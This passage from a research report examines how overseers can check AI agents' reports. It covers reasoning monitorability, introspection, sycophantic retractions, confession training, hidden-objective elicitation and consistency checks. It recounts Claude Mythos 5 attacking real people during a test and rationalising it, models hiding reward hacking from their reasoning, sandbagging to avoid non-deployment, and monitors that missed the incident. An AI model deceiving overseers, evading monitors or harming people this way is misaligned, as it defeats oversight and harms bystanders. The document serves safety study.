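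A model can also easily use a hint without writing it down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, distinguishes tasks a model can do only by reasoning in writing from tasks where it merely tends to reason that way. Written reasoning should be a better record of the first kind, since the model could not have done the task without it.

Fewer tasks now fall into that group. In the AISI tests that 凤凰网科技 reported, GPT-6 Astra solved 40-minute mathematics problems without written working, and these were far harder than the problems previously tested models could solve that way. The figure does not carry over exactly from competition problems to log review, but a person would need a few minutes at most to decide whether one error is serious. A current model could plausibly make that decision without writing anything about it, so the reasoning for log 212 might contain only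 the verdict.

OpenAI had earlier described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, while warning that this might not last. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had concluded that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Their paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), is the technical report behind the AISI findings. In one test, AISI told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. These models were following an instruction, and AISI has no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

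Training can make the record worse. If the reward depends on what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, whatever it goes on to do. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error in training Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, that exposed about 8 per cent of the model's reasoning to the reward. It is hard to say how much harm this did, and an overseer would normally have no way to find out that it had happened.

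### Whether models can report on their own processing

A model can't always report, when asked, what it left out of its reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get the correct answer, 95. But when asked how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is how people are taught to add in school.

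Later experiments found some real self-knowledge in models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey identified the pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, added it to the model while it was running, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it gave no false alarms in 100 control runs. Given this record, the model's report of an injected thought is useful evidence that one is present, but its failure to report one is almost no evidence that none is.

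Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model about its own report. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he also injected the matching concept into the activations from before that word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. So its reply depended on its earlier internal states as well as on the visible text. A new copy of the model that is given only the report has no access to those states. The experiment also shows how someone could tamper with those states and get a confident, false explanation.

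In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen 32B, an open model. The model nearly always denied that anything had happened, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detection. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in such models might work, reported detection rose from 0.3 per cent to nearly 40 per cent, with few extra false alarms. Whether the user got the better answer therefore depended on the prompt, even though the information was already in the model.

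In all these experiments, researchers plant a single concept and ask the model about it immediately. An error in a report on 400 logs may have causes spread over hundreds of thousands of tokens, some of which compaction has removed. Introspection at this level seems unlikely to diagnose such an error, although stronger models may do better.

### Giving way when challenged

An overseer who doubts the explanation will probably push back. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) told models that their correct answers seemed wrong and asked if they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Philippe Laban and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models on seven classification tasks in *Are You Sure?* The models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17 per cent between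 the first answer and the last.

Both studies used models that are now obsolete, and developers have worked on the problem since. In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that they still gave way in 58 per cent of cases. About three-quarters of these changes were from a wrong answer to a right one, but the researchers knew the right answers and argued for them whenever the model had started out wrong. An overseer questioning a report usually doesn't know the right answers.

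How much a retraction proves depends on how often the model also retracts claims that are true. If q is the share of claims that are wrong, a the chance that the model retracts a wrong claim, and b the chance that it retracts a right one, then

P(wrong | retracted) = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

In the running example, 4 of the 398 "clean" verdicts are wrong, so q is about 1 per cent. Suppose that when challenged, the agent retracts 90 per cent of wrong verdicts and 50 per cent of right ones (b). These rates are invented, but the 50 per cent is not far from what Laban and colleagues measured. An overseer who challenged all 398 verdicts would get about 200 retractions, of which three or four would be for logs that contain a failure. A retraction would therefore raise the chance that a log contains a failure from 1 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. If b were 2 per cent, a retraction would raise it to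 about 31 per cent, so it would help to measure b on logs known to be clean before interpreting a retraction.

A model can also refuse to give way when it should, and Claude Mythos 5 provides the best-documented example.

### The questioning of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 AISI was testing several models' hacking skills in exercises on simulated networks, with access to the real internet. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI counted 19 actions against real people and organisations that had no part in the exercise, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious run, the model targeted an uninvolved software developer while its written reasoning described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. When a human reviewer objected to its submission, the model called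 the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to fix it while trying to put the harmful content back.

The obvious explanation was that the model had mistaken real people for simulated ones. AISI and Anthropic each investigated, and both published their results on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model's situation from a compaction summary and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 corrections, each suggesting or stating that the developer was real and outside the exercise. Starting from the same summary, they either let the model carry on in a simulation with no internet access or asked it directly about the developer and the scope of the task. This let them compare what the model said with what it did when given the same information.

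With about four corrections, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 corrections, it continued in all 25 runs. The investigators then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. An overseer who had only asked the model about its conduct would have received a correct and reassuring answer.

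Six of the seven models compared, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, showed this gap. They often continued in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. But the result depended on the question. When the investigators asked instead whether the developer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

#### How the justifications held up

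Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification that Mythos 5 gave when it answered that the developer was simulated. The most common, found in 90 per cent of answers, was inferring that an AI system ran the developer's project because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human developers keep such files. In 34 per cent of answers, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so this route must be part of it, which assumes the conclusion. In 21 per cent, it pointed out that the project matched the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 12 per cent, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a synthetic world, although the year was 2026.

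Every invalid justification supported the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such errors, so lack of ability does not explain the pattern. The investigators call it "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model complete its task. They call their evidence for this cause indirect because they had no access to the training.

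The model's answers also changed depending on when it was asked. The further it got into its attack, the more often it said that the developer was simulated and the more often it gave invalid justifications. To see whether new evidence could explain this, the team had Opus 5 assess what the model had come across in 25 runs. The evidence pointed away from any link between the developer and the exercise in 18 runs, was neutral in 6, and supported a link in only 1.

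The investigators also told models to investigate the developer and report their conclusion, which is close to commissioning an AI-written report. Mythos 5 reported in every run that the developer was simulated, while the other models reported in most runs that the developer was real. The investigation was itself simulated, so the right inference is unclear. Even so, Mythos 5 would probably have answered follow-up questions with more of the same justifications.

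It can be hard to tell whether a model's explanation is a recollection or a new inference. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in 2 per cent of runs. When the investigators asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it named such a test in 45 per cent of answers. The answers don't show whether it had recognised the purpose during the runs without writing it down, or worked it out only when asked.

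Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on the investigated model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and that it is unclear how to verify either. They add that they could not have understood the incident at all without the reasoning. They had the full reasoning, but many products show only a summary. When they ran their replications with summarised reasoning, between 15 and 45 per cent of transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue. They think these refusals came from the separate model that wrote the summaries, so an overseer reading one would wrongly conclude that the agent itself had refused.

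#### Anthropic's assessments

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same events and counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behave better, but not on the reason. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic partly credits improved training, while AISI cannot rule out that newer models were careful because they recognised a test. Asking the models would do little to settle this, since a model that recognises a test may also see the question as part of the test.

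A month earlier, Anthropic had published a more detailed account of questioning in an assessment of other incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 had also reached the real internet during an exercise and caused harm there. The investigators paused the transcript at many points, inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and sampled answers. Shortly after the model committed to its harmful plan, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged a possible real-world effect. This fell to about 15 per cent some 180 actions later and to almost nothing after the first compaction, then rose to about 40 per cent after the second. Within the original session, the model's account of the same conduct thus varied greatly depending on when it was asked and what its notes contained.

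Acknowledgements rose from 13 to 27 per cent when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Answers to open questions such as "What's going on?" often differed from answers to pointed questions about the internet.

Pressing the model made it less candid. It sometimes conceded a small chance of real harm. When the investigators then asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56 per cent of cases and answered that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then, when challenged, called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 to 2 per cent or less. Anthropic observes that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of what the model believed.

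A second model, an unreleased one that had broken into outside systems, reacted in the opposite way. The investigators told the model that it had accepted weak signs of a simulation and explained away strong signs that its environment was real, then asked whether this was biased. The model conceded the point at least partly in every answer, and fully in 60 per cent of them. It was right to concede, but the question strongly led it to do so. Better evidence of the bias came from separate copies of the model, which were shown the same observations one at a time. They read 66 per cent of the observations as signs of the real internet, compared with 31 per cent in the original reasoning.

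The difference was far greater for Mythos 5. Fresh copies judged 79 per cent of the evidence to come from real systems, while the original reasoning had clearly labelled it as real in about 1 per cent of actions. A fresh copy can't reliably explain why a report came out as it did, but if it has the source material, it can judge that material better than the session that wrote the report, because it has no earlier conclusion to defend.

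Anthropic also compared the model's statements with its activations, using tools that translate activations into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's written reasoning called the environment simulated, the translations contained a signal that it was real, though the reasoning expressed no such doubt. Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive because the translations can contain fabricated details. It still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

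The assessment corrects Anthropic's July statement that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have made such a strong claim "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The company had trained the model, had its full reasoning and employed specialists in reading it, but was still misled at first. Anthropic's new monitors of written reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

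### What follow-up questions do well

Despite these cases, a model that has misbehaved will not always deny it. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at AISI, has given his personal view that AI systems which deliberately misbehave can usually be caught at present, sometimes because they admit it, and some developers now train models to admit it. Anthropic found no sign in Mythos 5's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, which may be why questioning it helped so little. If a model has misread the evidence, asking it about the evidence will often produce the same misreading.

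Questioning a model can still bring out information missing from its work. In the AISI experiments, models considered possible harm in their reasoning in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, yet when asked, most of the models consistently said that an attack would cause harm. Someone who had asked before the model acted would have had a good reason to stop it.

The most useful questions about a report are those whose answers the overseer can check without trusting the model, such as what "clean" means. The model may answer that it excluded errors the system recovered from. It may not have applied that rule, but the overseer can now decide whether the rule is acceptable and look for logs that break it. If the prompt defined "clean" differently, the discrepancy is worth knowing about, whatever caused it.

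It is better still to ask where the evidence is. The overseer can ask which lines of log 212 support the verdict and have the agent quote them word for word. A text search will show whether the quotation exists and where it is. The overseer can then read the lines around it to check whether it supports the claim.

Asking for lists helps an overseer find omissions. "Did you miss anything?" invites reassurance or an apology, depending on the model and the wording. "List every log that contains an error message, including errors you considered harmless" produces log numbers that software can compare with the files. If log 212 is on the list, the overseer can open it. If it contains an error message but isn't on the list, the agent may never have received the part with the error, and the record of what the software loaded should show whether it did.

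## Training models to report honestly when asked

Follow-up questions would be more useful if the overseer could count on truthful answers. Courts try to get human witnesses to tell the truth by putting them under oath, backed by the threat of prosecution for perjury. A model can't be fined or jailed, but its developer can reward truthful answers during training, and several groups have tried this since 2025.

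### Rewards and penalties in place of an oath

For a witness who cares only about the consequences, a lie pays when

G > pF

where G is the gain from lying, p the chance of getting caught and F the penalty. Cross-examination raises p, and harsher sentences raise F.

Developers can create similar incentives with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method has a similar weakness. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses training that rewards an agent for completing its task and penalises it when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If violations still earn more on average after the penalties, training can favour them, and further training may make the agent better at evading the monitor. In experiments, *Avoiding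 AI Deception* (2025) found that training against a lie detector can make a model either more honest or merely more evasive. Models became more honest under certain conditions, one of which was that the detector caught a large share of the lies.

Perjury law also threatens witnesses with punishment if they lie in the testimony they are about to give. By the time the overseer asks about log 212, training is over, and the model faces no penalty for a false answer. Training can only leave behind a tendency to answer truthfully, which may or may not carry over to reports that no grader scored.

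### How confessions work

OpenAI's method rewards a model for admitting its faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second text, called a confession, after its main answer. The process has four steps:

1. The model answers the user's request, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
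2. A system message, which is an instruction from the operator and not the user, asks for a confession. In it the model lists every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
4. The training software applies that score to the confession alone, so it never changes the reward for the main answer.

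Because of the fourth step, the model loses no reward by admitting a fault. If it cheated on a programming test and got full marks, it keeps those marks whether or not it confesses, and an accurate confession earns a further reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where offenders can report themselves and keep what they gained. The arrangement is more like immunity from prosecution than the threat of a perjury charge.

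Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the model failed to confess in a higher share of the cases where it did misbehave. If it had misbehaved in half of all cases, for example, that share would be 8.8 per cent.

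A grader that scores confessions can make mistakes too, and a model might learn to exploit them. OpenAI tested this with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The tasks called for sentences of set lengths, and the model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever its real length. In a letter from a fictional chef, it labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", then reported in its confession that it had not met the word counts. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of the bad answers, but the model confessed to more of them, eventually nearly all, even though the same grader scored the confessions.

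Barak and colleagues attribute this to how easy it is to tell the truth in a confession. Suppose a real solution to a programming task has a 10 per cent chance of passing and a cheat has a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average. A false denial in the confession might also work half of the time, but the model can easily support a true admission by showing how it cheated. Training favours the admission whenever the grader is more likely to accept a true admission than to be fooled by a false denial, so the grader doesn't have to be perfect.

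### What confessions miss

Almost all the missed faults came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Models confess more reliably to deliberate misconduct, since a model that cheated on purpose can easily point to the evidence. Similarly, an oath does less to reveal a human witness's honest mistakes than deliberate lies.

For the overseer with the 400 logs, the value of a confession therefore depends on why the agent left the four failures out of its report. If it had mentioned them in its written reasoning, an agent trained to confess would probably do so. If it had judged them harmless, it might list them among its judgement calls, which are probably the part to read first. But if the software had cut off the logs before the failures, the agent wouldn't know it had missed anything, and in its confession it would mark the instruction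 to review every log as followed.

A confession can also describe what a model did without explaining why. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training, using a newer version of the method. Confessions improved on most tests but appeared to get worse on one for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In that test, the model was warned that the developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit.

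Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed format creates another gap, since a model may confess honestly to what the form covers but leave out problems nobody thought to include, which written reasoning might reveal. But confessions still worked when the model had produced no written reasoning, which could become important as models do more of their work without writing it down.

OpenAI requests the confession in the same session that produced the answer, so an overseer who pastes a report into a new session and asks for a confession is not using the method OpenAI tested.

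### From factual errors to hidden objectives

A much simpler kind of training can make a model disclose something it has been told to hide. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used GPT-4.1 to generate 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and made 770 short dialogues from them. In each dialogue, the model answers the question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies truthfully. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training the finished model further on these dialogues. It learned to give some false answers and to admit them when asked.

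The researchers then gave the model longer tasks, with instructions that included an objective it had to keep strictly confidential. In one task, it had to arrange conference travel while booking only American Airlines flights, although these were far more expensive. In another, it had to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. After each task, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and, if so, what it was.

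The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to one. The fine-tuned model nearly always did, and it confessed falsely in at most 1 per cent of the cases where it had no secret objective. The researchers measured this with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of admissions that were true and R is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0 to 0.98.

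Getting the model to describe the objective was harder. The researchers divided each objective into three details and repeated the questioning ten times, counting a detail as recovered if it came up in at least five of them. They recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. When they gave the model an innocent cover story to use under questioning, the results stayed the same in three of the four tasks.

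Starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking for details worked best, while starting with more open-ended questions led to more denials and refusals. The model disclosed less when asked whether it had done anything harmful, partly because some of the objectives, such as booking overpriced flights, were undesirable without being obviously harmful.

The fine-tuning did not significantly change how often the model completed its secret objectives or escaped a monitor. Its admissions described what it had been instructed to do, whether or not it had succeeded. An overseer who got such an admission would still need the logs to find out what had happened.

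These secrets were also fairly easy to disclose, because the objective was in the model's context and the model only had to repeat it despite instructions not to. Fine-tuning had made the model somewhat less obedient in general. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's, it followed the system instruction 61 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the disclosures but was probably not the main cause. They also warn that a model might pursue an objective acquired in training without being able to describe it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported progress on this problem with a technique called introspection adapters, which trains a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning and also works on models fine-tuned in very different ways.

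### More honest or more thorough

Training in honesty seems to work only where the model would otherwise have been dishonest. When Li and colleagues trained a model only on admissions that its answers were wrong, supplying the wrong answers as ready-made text, most of the benefit disappeared. GPT-4.1 already judged its own answers correctly 99 per cent of the time in such dialogues, so it had little to learn from the admissions. Training it to give false answers without the admissions lowered that figure to 72 per cent, which left more for the admissions to correct.

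This raises a doubt about OpenAI's results. Its tests provoked bad behaviour in the main answer but were not designed to give the model a reason to lie in its confession. GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well before confession training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in those earlier confessions either. The training may therefore have made the model more thorough without making it more honest. That would still help an overseer, but it is little evidence of how a model with something to hide would respond.

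The word-counting experiment is better evidence of honesty, because the model had learned to deceive the grader and confessed anyway. However, OpenAI did not repeat the experiment without confession training, so it is unclear how much of the model's honesty came from that training. A clearer test would be to start with a model that lies in its confessions and see whether confession training stops it from lying.

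Anthropic's comparison of honesty techniques, published in November 2025, covered 32 models that researchers had made dishonest in different ways, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the research, reports that fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27 to 65 per cent, which still left about a third of the answers dishonest. Fine-tuning on self-reports of deception raised the rate to 52 per cent.

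Anthropic's researchers also tried to create a separate channel for honest text, much like OpenAI's confession. None of their versions worked better than training the model to be more honest in general and then asking it to answer in the special format. The channel may still be useful, since OpenAI trained a stronger model under different conditions, but the evidence so far doesn't show that separating the text makes it honest.

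The same comparison tested whether models could detect their own lies when asked about them separately. They scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true statement. Guessing would score 0.5.

Models that researchers build to lie may differ from those that give false answers in ordinary use. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies Chinese models that their developers trained to censor political topics. Asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, the Qwen3 models often give false answers but occasionally give correct ones, which suggests that they have the information. On 90 such questions, fine-tuning on unrelated honesty data was among the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers,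 though no technique eliminated the false ones. The models also classified their own answers as true or false nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

### Grading a confession without knowing the truth

All of these studies depend on someone knowing the truth. Li and colleagues knew each hidden objective because they had put it in the model's instructions, and Casademunt and colleagues could check answers against established facts. But an overseer asks for a self-report because nobody has established the facts yet. If the grader used in training lacks those facts too, it can only reward self-reports that seem true, and a model could learn to produce those.

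Even in experiments, it can be hard to tell whether a model is lying. A model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that many of the problems in evaluating lie detectors also affect simple follow-up questions such as "did you just lie?" *Did you lie?* (2026) examined seven families of models trained to show dishonest or similar behaviour, and for most of them it found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

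The same study built 13 models whose written reasoning confirmed that they believed something other than what they said. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (where guessing scores 50 per cent) of 81 to 85 per cent on models told to lie, but only 50 to 65 per cent on these 13. Tests on models told to lie may therefore overstate how well detectors work on models that learned to lie in training.

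OpenAI responds to the objection about grading by arguing that a confession is easier to verify than a whole answer. A grader has to examine all of a long answer to find every fault in it. A confession of a fault shows the grader where to look and usually includes evidence. OpenAI could therefore train confessions on ordinary training tasks, instead of a few special tests of honesty, and without labels showing whether the model had followed its instructions.

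This reply is convincing for admissions but much less so for denials. If the agent confesses that log 212 contains an error it treated as harmless, the overseer can check this in a few minutes. But if it says it reviewed every log correctly, checking that takes as much work as checking the report. A grader that cannot tell false denials from true ones will accept nearly all of them. In the earlier notation, h is then close to 1 and v cannot be much higher, so training does little to encourage the model to admit a fault.

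Developers can grade self-reports well on easier tasks and hope that honest reporting carries over to harder ones. The evidence from related methods is discouraging. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested techniques for steering models towards truthful output on tasks that people cannot check, and none worked reliably on all three of their challenges. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect lies, but on unfamiliar kinds of cases these models barely beat models without that training. Neither study tested confessions, which might carry over better. For now, an overseer has more reason to act on an admitted fault than to be reassured by a confession that lists none.

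### How a penalty can remove the disclosure

Training can also make a model less open about its conduct. Google made a mistake much like Anthropic's with Claude Mythos Preview, but was able to measure the effect. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the mistake as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The mistake occurred in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly, also applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more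 frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

If the number of hacks rose by 26 per cent, as the features associated with them did, there would have been 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only the disclosed hacks would have seen them fall from 89 to 80 and might have concluded that the training was working.

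OpenAI's separate reward is meant to prevent this, because confessing does not reduce the model's reward for the task. The protection could weaken if confessions affected decisions outside training. A developer might train several versions of a model and release the one that confesses to the fewest faults. That version might have the fewest faults, or it might leave more of them unreported. The developer could only tell by counting faults without relying on confessions, for example by having people read a random sample of logs in full.

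## Checking a report by asking the same thing in different ways

People take a long time to read full logs, so an overseer may want a faster check that doesn't depend on the model reporting its own faults. Consistency probing means asking for the same fact several times, or in several ways, and comparing the answers.

Lawyers look for contradictions because two conflicting statements can't both be true. In the biblical story of Susanna, Daniel separates her two accusers and asks each of them which tree they saw her under. One names a mastic and the other an oak, which discredits their story without Daniel needing to know anything about the trees. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, quote the courtroom line "Were you lying then or are you lying now?", which they trace to a Billy Wilder film.

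If two answers from a model contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. But people usually want to conclude that answers are true because they agree, which is only reliable if true statements tend to recur and false ones tend to vary. When a model reports what is in a log, the text of the log keeps its answers consistent. If it invents a detail, the log has nothing to keep that detail the same, so another run may well produce a different one.

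It is better to repeat a question in separate sessions than within one. Unlike human witnesses, two new sessions of a model can't agree on a story beforehand, because neither has any memory of the other. Within a single session, the first answer is still in the context, so the model may repeat it, or drop it under pressure.

### Running the report again

The simplest method is to have the model write the whole report several times. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 passages about subjects with Wikipedia articles, then generated 20 more versions of each at a higher temperature. They scored every sentence in the original passage against the new versions. In the variant that is easiest to follow, a model reads each new version and answers whether it supports the sentence. The score is

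S(i) = (1/N) Σ_n x(i, n)

where N is the number of reruns and x(i, n) is 0 if rerun n supports sentence i, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the answer is unclear. A sentence that no rerun supports scores 1. The other four variants replace the model's yes or no with measures such as similarity of wording or the probability of a contradiction.

Human annotators checked all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73 per cent of them. The method identified the false sentences considerably better than GPT-3's token probabilities did. But current models invent facts much less often than GPT-3 did, so the method now has to find a few false sentences among many true ones.

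The method also scores only the sentences in the original, so it usually misses omissions. To find those, someone has to look in the reruns for statements that the original lacks. The report on the 400 logs is easier to check than most because it includes the claim that the other 398 logs are clean. A rerun that lists a failure in log 212 contradicts that claim.

### Measuring the spread of meanings

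Two reruns can use different words for the same fact. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by comparing meanings. Their target was confabulation, by which they mean a false answer that is also arbitrary, so that it changes with the random draw. Their method has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten.
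2. A second program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other.
3. The software calculates how widely the answers spread across the groups.

The measure of spread is semantic entropy,

SE = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c. If the model's token probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each group works about as well.

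Suppose the overseer asks ten times how the run in log 212 ended. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If the system recovered in seven answers, crashed in two and timed out in one, the entropy is about 0.80 (using natural logarithms). If all ten answers have different meanings, the entropy is 2.30.

Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated on exact wording.

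Longer texts need more preparation. When the researchers regenerated sentences from biographies written by GPT-4, a new sentence might cover someone's family where the original had covered their profession. They therefore split the biographies into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer those questions again.

In these tests, the researchers withheld the source passages because models that had them made too few mistakes to study. The results therefore show how well the method catches errors of recall. By contrast, a model summarising logs has at least some of the logs in its context, and its typical error is to leave something out.

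Later work has made the method more efficient and combined it with others. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reached the same performance with 41 per cent fewer answers on average. On a newer benchmark, *BEACON* (2026) found that semantic entropy alone scored only 0.595 and checks in the style of SelfCheckGPT 0.579, while a combination of 31 signals reached 0.825. The 0.825 came from the system's best run on its developers' own benchmark, so it may do less well elsewhere. The older methods' low scores are still a reason not to rely on either alone.

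### One model questioning another

Cross-examination is more flexible than rerunning a report, which repeats the same question, because the questioner can ask about other things that would have to be true if the claim were true. Cohen and colleagues had one model, the examiner, question another, the examinee, about a single factual claim. The examiner wrote questions about the claim, read the answers, and could ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds before deciding whether the claim was correct. The examiner and the examinee could be the same model with different prompts.

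In one example, the examiner tested the claim that the Greek god of marriage is Hera by asking who the god of marriage was and whether Hera had any connection with marriage. The examinee answered that the god was Hymenaeus and that Hera was the goddess of marriage, and the examiner rejected the claim.

Examinations averaged six or seven questions. Across several sets of questions and models, the method generally caught more than 70 per cent of false claims, and more than 80 per cent of the claims it rejected were false. It did best with ChatGPT on questions about less popular subjects, when it examined each claim three times and used the majority verdict. In that test it caught 84 per cent of false claims, while simply asking "Are you sure?" caught 36 per cent. Its F1 score was 0.854, compared with at most 0.652 for the simpler methods. Without follow-up questions, the share of false claims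 that GPT-3 caught fell by 6 to 10 percentage points.

The researchers also told the models to make up false answers and then examined those answers. ChatGPT rejected between 87 and 99 per cent of its own made-up claims. But the prompt only asked the examinee to answer questions about the claim, so this result is weak evidence about a model that is trying to defend a false story.

To understand the failures, Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations. In about 80 per cent of those where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered the examiner's questions falsely. In one case, the claim was that an octahedron has eight corners. When asked how many corners it has, the examinee repeated that it has eight and added that three edges meet at each. This is true of a cube, but an octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each. The researchers suggest that in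 such cases the model has learned many false facts that are "mutually consistent", so the examiner has no contradiction to find.

All these models are obsolete, and a stronger examiner would catch the error from its own knowledge of what an octahedron is. But an examiner that has never seen log 212 has no such knowledge to use. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) still notes that searching for contradictions is limited because many false statements do not produce any.

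### Why some errors survive every rerun

A small calculation shows which errors reruns can find. Suppose a report gives an invented time for a crash, and that each independent rerun has a 0.3 probability of repeating it. The probability that four reruns all repeat it is

0.3⁴ = 0.0081

or 0.8 per cent. Now suppose that the software cut off log 212 before the failure, and the agent calls the log clean with probability 0.95 each time. The probability that the mistake survives four reruns is

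0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

or 81 per cent. Ten reruns would still all agree on it 60 per cent of the time, and it would take 59 to bring that below 5 per cent.

Reruns therefore expose chance errors but miss most systematic ones. If a set of reports contained 90 chance errors and 10 systematic ones with these probabilities, four reruns would leave about one chance error and eight systematic ones undetected. An overseer who deleted everything that varied would have far fewer errors left, but almost all of them would be ones that more reruns are unlikely to find.

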